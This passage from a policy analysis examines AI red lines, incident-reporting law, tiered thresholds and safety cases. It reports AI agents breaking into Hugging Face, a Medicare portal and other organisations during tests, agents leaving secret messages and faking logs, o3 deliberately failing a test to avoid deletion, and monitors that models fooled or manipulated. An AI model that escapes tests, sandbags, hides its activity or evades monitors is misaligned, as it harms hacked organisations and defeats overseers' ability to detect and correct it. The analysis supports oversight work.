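A government can learn from registration that a model exists, but not how it behaves. The incident reporting in the IDAIS statement from Venice could show how it behaves, but experts and national authorities would have to work out the details. The signatories didn't define an AI incident or set a deadline for reporting one. They also didn't say that developers must report incidents, although developers are usually the only ones who know about them. The statement also mentions central databases for tracking incidents, but as part of monitoring after deployment. Read strictly, that would exclude accidents with models a company uses only internally.

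The statement also doesn't describe the contents of the national contingency plans or the global plan for "severe AI incidents and catastrophic risks". Emergency plans in other fields typically specify who takes charge, whom they must alert and what they may switch off, and the people involved rehearse the plans. The global AI plan would have to cover cases where the developer is in one country, the data centre in another and the damage in a third.

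Governments have shown some interest in this idea, but their steps so far are early and don't specify whom an official should call. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 included emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats, but Concordia AI noted that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. A year later, President Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo collecting such statements by MIRI, an American research institute. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records closed-door talks on the institutions and infrastructure that countries would need to prepare for serious incidents.

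### Incident reporting in law

Legislators have had to write the definitions that the Venice signatories left out. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

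- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

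Arnold and Llerena checked the Hugging Face breach against this list. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they may have just been using every means available to solve the task, and the public didn't know at the time whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach was arguably not reportable in California, or in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition.

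METR, a research non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, later found more evidence of deception: the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services had told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

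Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on facts that a developer often cannot know until someone has investigated, such as whether a model deceived it or whether an event points to catastrophe. They propose a duty to report events that are likely to change what governments know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. This duty would also cover models that the public cannot use.

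A spokesperson for the office replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair concern, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. But the current report requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so a law could widen the definition of a reportable incident a good deal before reporting became a burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. They would also give agencies powers to investigate, because agencies can't learn from a short description how strong the test environment was or how long the developer took to notice the escape.

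*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The EU's definition is wider in some respects. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for these providers suggests deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure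 to fifteen for some other harms. The suggested deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is five days.

China's 2023 rules require generative AI providers to report illegal content they discover. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of affected networks to report larger incidents within a few hours at most. That duty falls on the victim of an attack, who may not know that an AI agent carried it out.

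### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI researchers had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. Early on 19 June it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server and retrieved both public and non-public files.

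OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

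The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that officials were angry that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach.

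The government heard nothing for 83 days. For up to 54 of them OpenAI apparently didn't know either, and a duty to report can't start until someone notices the incident. Of the Venice measures, only continuous automated assessment of how models behave could have made OpenAI notice much sooner, but the signatories proposed it for models after deployment, and this agent was internal. Registration would have made little difference, because OpenAI would have registered the model with an American authority, and the entry wouldn't have shown what the agent was doing that morning.

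OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send the email. A reporting duty would have helped if it had a deadline and covered the incident. Counting from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have brought the news forward two weeks, to 27 August, and the European code's five-day deadline would have brought it forward to 17 August. The Venice statement has no deadline, so a company could take a month and still claim to have followed it.

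The last nine days of the delay occurred inside the Australian government. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. If the international body proposed in Venice had existed and had given national safety authorities a shared list of contacts, Australia's AI Safety Institute could have known about the incident by 10 September. The global contingency plan might not have applied, because the signatories intended it for severe incidents and this one is not known to have exposed any personal data.

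The measures agreed in Venice would therefore have changed little as written, but a government could turn them into a useful rule by adding a deadline, a contact point and a definition that covers internal models. Australia will soon have to make these choices, because its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Copying California's SB 53 would not be enough, because the breach does not appear to qualify for reporting under that law. It injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, and the published timeline doesn't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to a California office. The law allows that office to pass reports to state authorities and the US federal government, but doesn't instruct it to tell the country that was hacked.

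## What do the texts require of AI systems that stay short of a red line?

A ban on the worst conduct can make everything else look acceptable. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation, comes close to this objection in its guide to campaigning for red lines. It supports bans on some technologies, including certain biometric ones, but reports that some campaigners expect calls for a ban to produce a permissive law instead, especially where a state has already invested in the technology. It warns that permissive rules can encourage and legitimise the uses they allow. In June 2023, for example, the European Parliament voted to ban several kinds of biometric mass surveillance. Negotiators then weakened the ban, and ARTICLE 19 finds significant loopholes in the final AI Act. Officials can cite an exemption as permission, which they could not do if the law did not mention the practice.

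A developer whose frontier AI model scored just under a limit might treat the result as clearance, and its competitors would then have a reason to go equally close. The FAQ for the Global Call for AI Red Lines describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, so a lot of harmful conduct will fall outside them. Its example on persuasion covers only the use of systems demonstrably more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations, so it would not prohibit a system that was only as persuasive as the best human propagandist.

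David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, makes a related objection on the forum LessWrong. He supports red lines backed by enforcement, but criticises the current strategy of drawing unenforceable ones, which he thinks makes breaking them inevitable. He compares it to an old joke about a reservoir where someone moves the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign further down whenever the water gets too low. If new red lines replaced broken ones in the same way, each would allow more than the last.

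A government could impose duties that start well before a red line, so that conduct just short of the line does not look acceptable. This fits the view of Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, that red lines separate harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms that no safeguard can fix. On that view, systems short of a line would still need better design and oversight, but only some of the texts ask for them.

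### Early-warning thresholds in Venice

The signatories of the IDAIS statement from Venice gave the fullest answer. Their early-warning thresholds are capability levels showing that a model may cross a red line or come close to one. This creates three tiers:

- **Below the early-warning threshold**, a model needs only limited testing and evaluation.
- **Above the threshold**, it needs more rigorous assurance. The signatories considered tests too coarse to guarantee safety, so they wanted developers to submit a safety case. States could also require expert approval of the case.
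- **At the red line**, the prohibition applies. Developers must show national authorities beforehand that their systems will not cross it.

A regulator applying this to the Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses might set the early-warning threshold at completing an attack on a practice network with some human help. A model that could find only simple bugs would stay in the lowest tier. One that completed the practice attack would move up a tier, even if it had harmed nobody and usually refused such requests, because the threshold depends on what a model can do.

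The regulator would also have to decide how far below the red line to put the threshold. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, the time between reaching the threshold and reaching the line is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(level at red line ÷ level at threshold).

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability doubles about every seven months. Suppose, for illustration, that the red line were at tasks that take a person 16 hours and the threshold at 4 hours. Task length would have to double twice to go from the threshold to the red line, so the regulator would have 14 months' warning. If the doubling time fell to four months, the regulator would have only eight months, and a developer that tested once a year could miss the middle tier between the two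 entirely. The Venice signatories wanted "regular testing" but did not say how often.

They also didn't set the thresholds, writing only that "we should" set them. They required a safety case for models above "specified thresholds", but didn't make clear whether the early-warning threshold is also the one that triggers it. If the safety-case threshold were higher, models between the two would need stricter assurance of an unspecified kind.

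Even so, the objection applies less to the Venice statement than to a bare list of prohibitions, because under the statement a developer has to prove more as it gets closer to a red line. The signatories also wanted states to require regular testing and independent audits, and they did not restrict either to models above an early-warning threshold.

### Tripwires

The Venice statement mentions tripwires twice, both times in a list of emergency preparations and without a definition. Tripwires seem to have a different purpose from early-warning thresholds. Crossing an early-warning threshold requires a developer to provide better evidence, whereas a tripwire would presumably make someone act, for example by pausing a training run. The trigger could be a capability or an event, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent leaving its test environment.

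To use a tripwire, a government would have to specify the condition that triggers it, who watches for that condition, what happens when it occurs and who may lift the response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the FAQ quotes, contains a rule close to this. If a model reaches a critical level of cyberattack capability, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The rule includes a condition and a response, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model has met the condition.

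Experts were still working on this problem more than a year after Venice, when 76 of them from 16 countries met in a closed-door session in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises the session, includes a recommendation for "capability-based stop-gaps" that would automatically bring in stricter restrictions when AI reached certain milestones, but it describes the thresholds as "yet to be defined". Participants pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI, and that this happens gradually, so any cut-off would seem arbitrary. That makes a threshold harder to defend politically, but it could still work, as speed limits do even though they are somewhat arbitrary.

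### The other statements and the Global Call

The Beijing statement has one threshold below its red lines, and it triggers only registration. After that, the statement adds no precautions as a model gets closer to a line. Developers must show that their systems will not cross the lines, but this burden is the same for a model barely above the registration threshold as for one almost able to attack a power grid. The objection is therefore much stronger against Beijing than against Venice.

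The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement does not divide developers' duties into tiers, so the duties would apply however far a model was from a red line. The Tsinghua notice on the London statement also gives no threshold for the stronger safeguards on frontier models.

The core text of the Global Call sets no requirements for AI systems that stay short of a red line. The "shared thresholds" it mentions are the red lines themselves. In the FAQ, the organisers present licences and audits as ways to enforce the prohibitions. These could in principle also carry conditions for systems short of a line, but the organisers don't describe any.

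The one exception is the FAQ's example on children, which includes impact assessments and continuous monitoring. The organisers reason that harm to children builds up over time and may not be visible at first. A companion chatbot might make a child more isolated over months without ever producing anything illegal. Monitoring could detect this harm even though a prohibition on particular outputs would not cover it.

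The example closely resembles recommendations from the London session, which went further. The Future Society records a proposal to regulate child-facing AI as strictly as medicines, with independent audits before a product reaches the market. The London recommendation on monitoring covered every AI system with a large user base, while the FAQ applies monitoring only to systems for children. The recommended monitoring included tracking real-world performance, automated channels for reporting incidents and periodic outside checks.

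Some participants warned that broad restrictions could limit children's freedom of expression or stop them from learning to live with AI. This is a good argument for a middle tier, because a useful tutoring program could pass an assessment but a ban would block it.

### Monitoring after release

The Venice signatories thought testing before release was not enough, because advanced systems will increasingly interact with users and with one another, creating risks that are hard to predict. They suggested continuous automated assessment, which could mean software that scans a model's actions for signs of hacking and alerts a person. A central incident database would let developers learn from one another's failures, if someone noticed and reported them.

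They also wanted automated run-time checks. A safety case rests on assumptions about the setting, for example that the model cannot reach the internet or that a person approves each payment. Software would keep testing these assumptions while the model was operating, and would safely shut it down if they no longer held.

Experience after release already influences safety judgments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The reliability of such evidence depends on the monitoring behind it, as Anthropic's own tests showed later in the year.

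### The Claude test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed.

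The harm Anthropic described was much smaller than the "serious financial losses" in the Beijing red line, so judged by what the models did, their conduct was dangerous but short of a red line. A strict reader could still argue that the line concerns what a system is able to do, and that the models might have been able to do worse.

The tests were safe only if the models couldn't reach the internet, and checking for access during the runs could have stopped them. Software could have tried to contact an outside address before each run and every few minutes during it, and ended the run if the connection succeeded. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an hourly check would have cut them short.

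The check would have to examine the network itself, because the models' own reasoning was unreliable. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September, after finding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly (Anthropic, 2026). In a simulated repeat of the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

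Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. The Venice statement's phrase "continuous automated assessment" could describe either kind, so a regulator would need to be more specific.

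Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It found the first three cases in July by searching 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the intrusions, so an incident database that relied on victims' reports would not have included them.

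The search missed the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR was therefore taking some reassurance from the model's public record while nobody knew about this incident. The incident doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards rather than in public use. Still, the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence about the model than it seemed.

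As with the Medicare breach, the Venice measures would probably not have covered these tests, because the signatories tied run-time checks to deployment. A law based on the statement would have to extend the checks to testing, when a model may run without its usual safeguards.

Checking the setting isn't always enough, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model access, so a check for an open connection would have found nothing wrong. Stopping the model would have required a person or another program to monitor what it did with the connection.

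### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some developers already set their own thresholds in safety frameworks. These company policies describe which capabilities would make a model too risky without further protection, and what the company will do when a model has them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of this risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

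The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The High level works much like the middle tier in the Venice statement. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A middle tier can therefore change what developers do before there is proof that a model has reached a red line.

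Companies use the term "red line" more loosely than the Global Call, which uses it to mean a prohibition under any circumstances. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes red lines in companies' safety frameworks as thresholds at which the risk is too high to keep scaling or deploying a system. Better safeguards may lower the risk and let the developer continue. The Global Call's organisers still cite these frameworks as early versions of red lines, but add that the companies' definitions need harmonising and strengthening.

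Each company also chooses which risks its framework covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for justifying its exclusions, because the framework gave no reason for leaving out risks such as manipulation or loss of control. It also scored 0% for efforts to identify unknown risks, whether by the company or by outsiders. A model could become highly manipulative without reaching any threshold in such a policy.

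It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Companies' own judgments can also be poorly supported. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion.

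### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's three zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that resembles the Venice scheme more closely. According to Concordia AI, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already suggested yellow and red lines at the 2024 World AI Conference, two months before the Venice dialogue. He called his approach the "45-degree law", meaning that safety should improve in proportion to capabilities. *Towards AI-45° Law*, published in December 2024, describes the yellow line in almost the same terms as Venice's early-warning thresholds. It calls for only basic testing of models below the line and more rigorous assurance for those above it.

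In the 2025 framework, a red line marks an intolerable outcome and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to one. To draw the lines, developers consider where someone deploys a model, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities make the harm possible. The lines create three zones:

- **Green:** routine deployment with continuous monitoring
- **Yellow:** stronger safeguards and controlled deployment
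- **Red:** suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risk

The green zone is stricter than the lowest tier in the Venice statement, which requires only limited testing. In the green zone, even a model far from a red line is monitored continuously, so the objection applies less to this framework.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the zones to 18 models from American, Chinese and European developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the models crossed a red line. The February 2026 edition, by Liu and colleagues, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updates five of the seven risk areas. Its overview no longer gives a zone for each experiment.

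| Risk area | Zones of the 18 models, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None past the yellow line | Models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those needing long planning |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models markedly more capable |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with 1–5% flawed examples was enough to cause wider dishonesty |
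| Uncontrolled AI research | None past the yellow line | Agents developed unsafe habits through their own memory and tools; reminders helped only superficially |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which agents face termination |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone | No update |

The yellow line, the framework's middle tier, let the evaluators report that most models were already persuasive enough to need stronger safeguards. With only red lines, all 18 models would have passed and looked equally safe. The Global Call's example for persuasion also sets a very high bar, superhuman ability combined with mass manipulation.

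The evaluation also has limits. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it needed more detailed analysis. The 2026 edition doesn't update its assessment of these risks, although they are among the most dangerous. The findings on cyberattacks are out of date, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real systems. A yellow rating also doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, and the laboratory can't make another company control the deployment of a model it has rated.

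### Harms that no tier reaches

All these tiers depend on how close a system is to a severe harm that is already listed. Many everyday harms come from ordinary software that would never reach an early-warning threshold. AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* lists several, including using surveillance data to set prices or wages, denying health insurance claims with AI, and selling data from the monitoring of workers. Neither the Venice tiers nor the Global Call's example on children covers these. AI Now proposes prohibiting them too, which would lengthen the list of red lines without creating a middle tier.

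Participants in the London session discussed decisions on welfare, asylum and criminal sentences, and wanted people to have a real way to challenge them. The FAQ has no equivalent. The Global Call's core text names mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but neither the ten example prohibitions nor the middle tier for children addresses it. A more capable model may make some of these problems worse, but the harm depends mostly on how an employer, insurer or government uses it.

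Proponents reply that red lines are a minimum. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls them a "crucial minimum baseline" and "not a complete solution for all AI risks". According to the article, agreement on red lines would prepare the way for wider cooperation, including shared standards and incident reporting. The article also describes a grey area between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, but this is uncertainty about where a line falls, which policymakers are supposed to narrow. It adds no duties for systems that are clearly on the permitted side.

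Another reply is that a well-chosen red line already requires work on systems that never cross it. The World Economic Forum (2025) argued that complying with a red line should be hard enough that developers need system-wide monitoring, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability. This is convincing for rules on behaviour, such as the one against self-replication, if developers must prove compliance in advance. It is less convincing for rules on use, since a ban on social scoring, for example, gives an insurer no reason to check the software that rejects its customers' claims.

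The treaty's wording would also determine whether red lines remain a minimum. The Global Call's organisers want the treaty to harmonise national rules, but they don't say whether a country could still adopt stricter ones. Without a clause allowing stricter rules, companies could argue that a national law on systems short of a red line conflicts with the common standard.

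## What would developers have to prove before release?

Tests of a frontier AI model often don't show clearly whether it is safe. The developer could still release the model if a regulator had to prove it dangerous, but would have to wait for better evidence if the developer had to prove it safe. The IDAIS statements put the burden of proof on developers, but they differ on what would count as proof.

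### The standard of proof in each statement

The IDAIS statement from Beijing gives three examples of how developers could "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, and they differ greatly in strength. In an empirical evaluation, a developer tests the model and reports the results, which cover only the situations tested. A quantitative guarantee limits how often a failure can occur, for example to less than once in a million uses. A mathematical proof could rule the failure out altogether, but only if someone first defines the failure precisely, and nobody has done that for an AI system that acts to "unduly increase its power and influence". Proofs are more realistic for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that controls which commands the model may run.

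The signatories introduced these examples with "such as", so a developer could offer any of them, or something else. A company with good test results and a company with a mathematical proof could both say they had met the Beijing standard.

The Venice signatories went further and wanted a "high-confidence safety case", which the IDAIS text defines as a "quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. This rules out a case made only of reassuring descriptions. But the definition does not specify how safe the design must be, and the scientific community has no procedure for deciding whether it is convinced. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so a regulator would have to appoint a panel, and the choice of members could decide the result.

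The reprint in Noema defines the safety case differently, requiring it to show a "low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner", with no mention of quantitative analysis or of convincing scientists. A developer could satisfy this version with a clear argument that harm is unlikely, without calculating how unlikely. Anyone turning the statement into law would have to choose between the two definitions, neither of which sets a numerical threshold.

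For Shanghai, the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists only activities, such as safety evaluations and monitoring. A developer could carry out all of them and still find that its model was dangerous. The summary does not specify which findings would block a release, so it sets no standard of proof.

### How a safety case works

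Safety cases are a type of assurance case. In a talk for engineers, Stroud (2026) described an assurance case as evidence and arguments that support a claim, and said it should be convincing and understandable. The claim is about a particular system in a particular setting. The developer breaks it down into smaller claims that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence such as test results or design documents. The developer also lists the assumptions that must stay true for the argument to work.

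*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the nuclear, aviation and autonomous-vehicle industries all use safety cases, but that it was largely unclear at the time what one for frontier AI would look like. A safety case is more useful than a folder of test results mainly because a reviewer can follow the reasoning and look for its weakest step.

If a government made the Beijing rule on self-replication law, a developer might claim that its model, while running on the company's own servers, cannot create a working copy of itself without a person's approval. To make a copy, the model would need its own weights, computers to run them on, and a way to avoid being stopped. A short safety case could address each of these requirements.

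| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot take its own weights | Its account has no access to the machines that store them, and a limit on outgoing data would make the transfer very slow | Nobody gives the model wider permissions, and the limit covers every route out |
| The model cannot get computers to run a copy | In tests, it fails to rent servers or to start cloud jobs without approval | The model tried its hardest in the tests |
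| Staff would stop an attempt in time | Testers imitate an escaping model, and the monitoring system catches them | The monitoring covers everything the model runs, and the model is no better at hiding than the testers |

With the data limit, developers can give quantitative evidence without running millions of tests. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If the company's network let out only one gigabyte a day, transferring the whole model would take 800 days.

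This case has gaps. The Beijing rule also covers building a successor, so a model that writes training code would need a separate argument. The case also would not work for a model with published weights, because anyone could give the model a copy of its weights and a rented server. The developer would then have to show that the model was incapable of using them.

Real companies have had gaps of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without their company's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. A METR tester working inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored,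 and monitors that were very easy to manipulate.

Those findings would undermine every row of the table. The remaining reason for confidence was that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage. A developer can base a safety case on a model's lack of skill, but must then renew the case whenever the model improves.

### What "quantitative" demands

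A developer could also try to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose it runs *n* independent trials and the model never tries to copy itself. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

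p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 3,000 clean trials, a developer can therefore claim a failure rate of at most about one in a thousand. To claim one in a million, it needs about three million clean trials. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

At ten minutes per trial, three million trials take 500,000 hours, or about three weeks with 1,000 copies of the model running at once. A large AI company could afford this, but many outside testers could not. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast-rising compute costs and the pace of development were already straining evaluators.

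One in a million is also not very low for a popular product. A model that performs 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day and stay within the bound. To show that it should expect at most one failure across all public use, a developer would need to run about three times as many trials as there will be uses, without a failure.

A safety case can reduce the number of trials by combining several protections. In the sketch above, an escape succeeds only if all three steps fail. If each fails at most 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing is

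0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

To have 95% confidence in all three limits at once, the developer needs about 410 clean trials for each step, or 1,230 in total instead of three million. This smaller number is enough only if the failures are independent. A model that could trick an engineer into widening its permissions might also know how to write misleading logs, so whatever defeated one protection could defeat the others. In the worst case, the true failure rate would be close to 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed figure.

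### Tests that a model can recognise

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Its score therefore understated its knowledge of chemistry.

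The effect on the upper bound can be severe. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of them. Only the other trials reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n).

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, three million clean trials support a limit of only one in 10,000. If it recognises them all, the trials give no limit, however many the developer runs. The developer is also unlikely to know *r* accurately. Models can also mistake real systems for tests, since the Claude models that broke into real systems had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

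Even if models could not recognise tests, the Venice signatories' objection that testing is too coarse would remain. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue similarly, from conventional safety engineering, that engineers who need very high confidence in a system must thoroughly understand how it works inside as well as test it.

For failures that could destroy an airliner, aviation regulators usually aim for a rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this, so it relies largely on analysis of the design. AI developers cannot yet do the same, because a model's abilities come from training and nobody can fully explain how they work. For now, a safety case is stronger where it relies on things engineers understand, such as permissions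 and data limits.

### Published cases and what reviewers found

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) co-wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, and a sketch of a safety case based on monitoring and other controls. These documents show what an argument could look like and make no claim that any particular product is safe.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to what the Venice signatories wanted, because they make claims about actual models and outsiders have reviewed them. When METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. A reviewer who read only the report would probably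 have missed this, which supports the Venice request for access to staff. The reviewers also noted that they had yet to see a rigorous long-term plan for dealing with AI sabotage.

In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the parts Anthropic planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly but would have been better with more analysis in places. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with the later draft.

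METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and found the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed with its conclusion after taking later evidence into account. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, Anthropic's case would have failed and the release would have had to wait, even if the model was safe. The Venice signatories wanted the safety case before deployment, but the model was already on the market when METR published these reviews.

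OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) makes a broader proposal. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This is earlier than the Venice deadline. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

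The proposal came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. A written safety case would have contained the same mistaken assumption, but an outside reviewer could have asked for the evidence behind it. OpenAI now requires its most capable training runs to have a monitoring system that checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing required, so good evidence for a safety case can be expensive even for the richest developers.

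### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring matters to many safety cases, including the sketch above, because it can catch failures that tests have missed. In May 2026 AISI published a study, based partly on 25 expert interviews, of how monitoring could deteriorate. In December its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical paper behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

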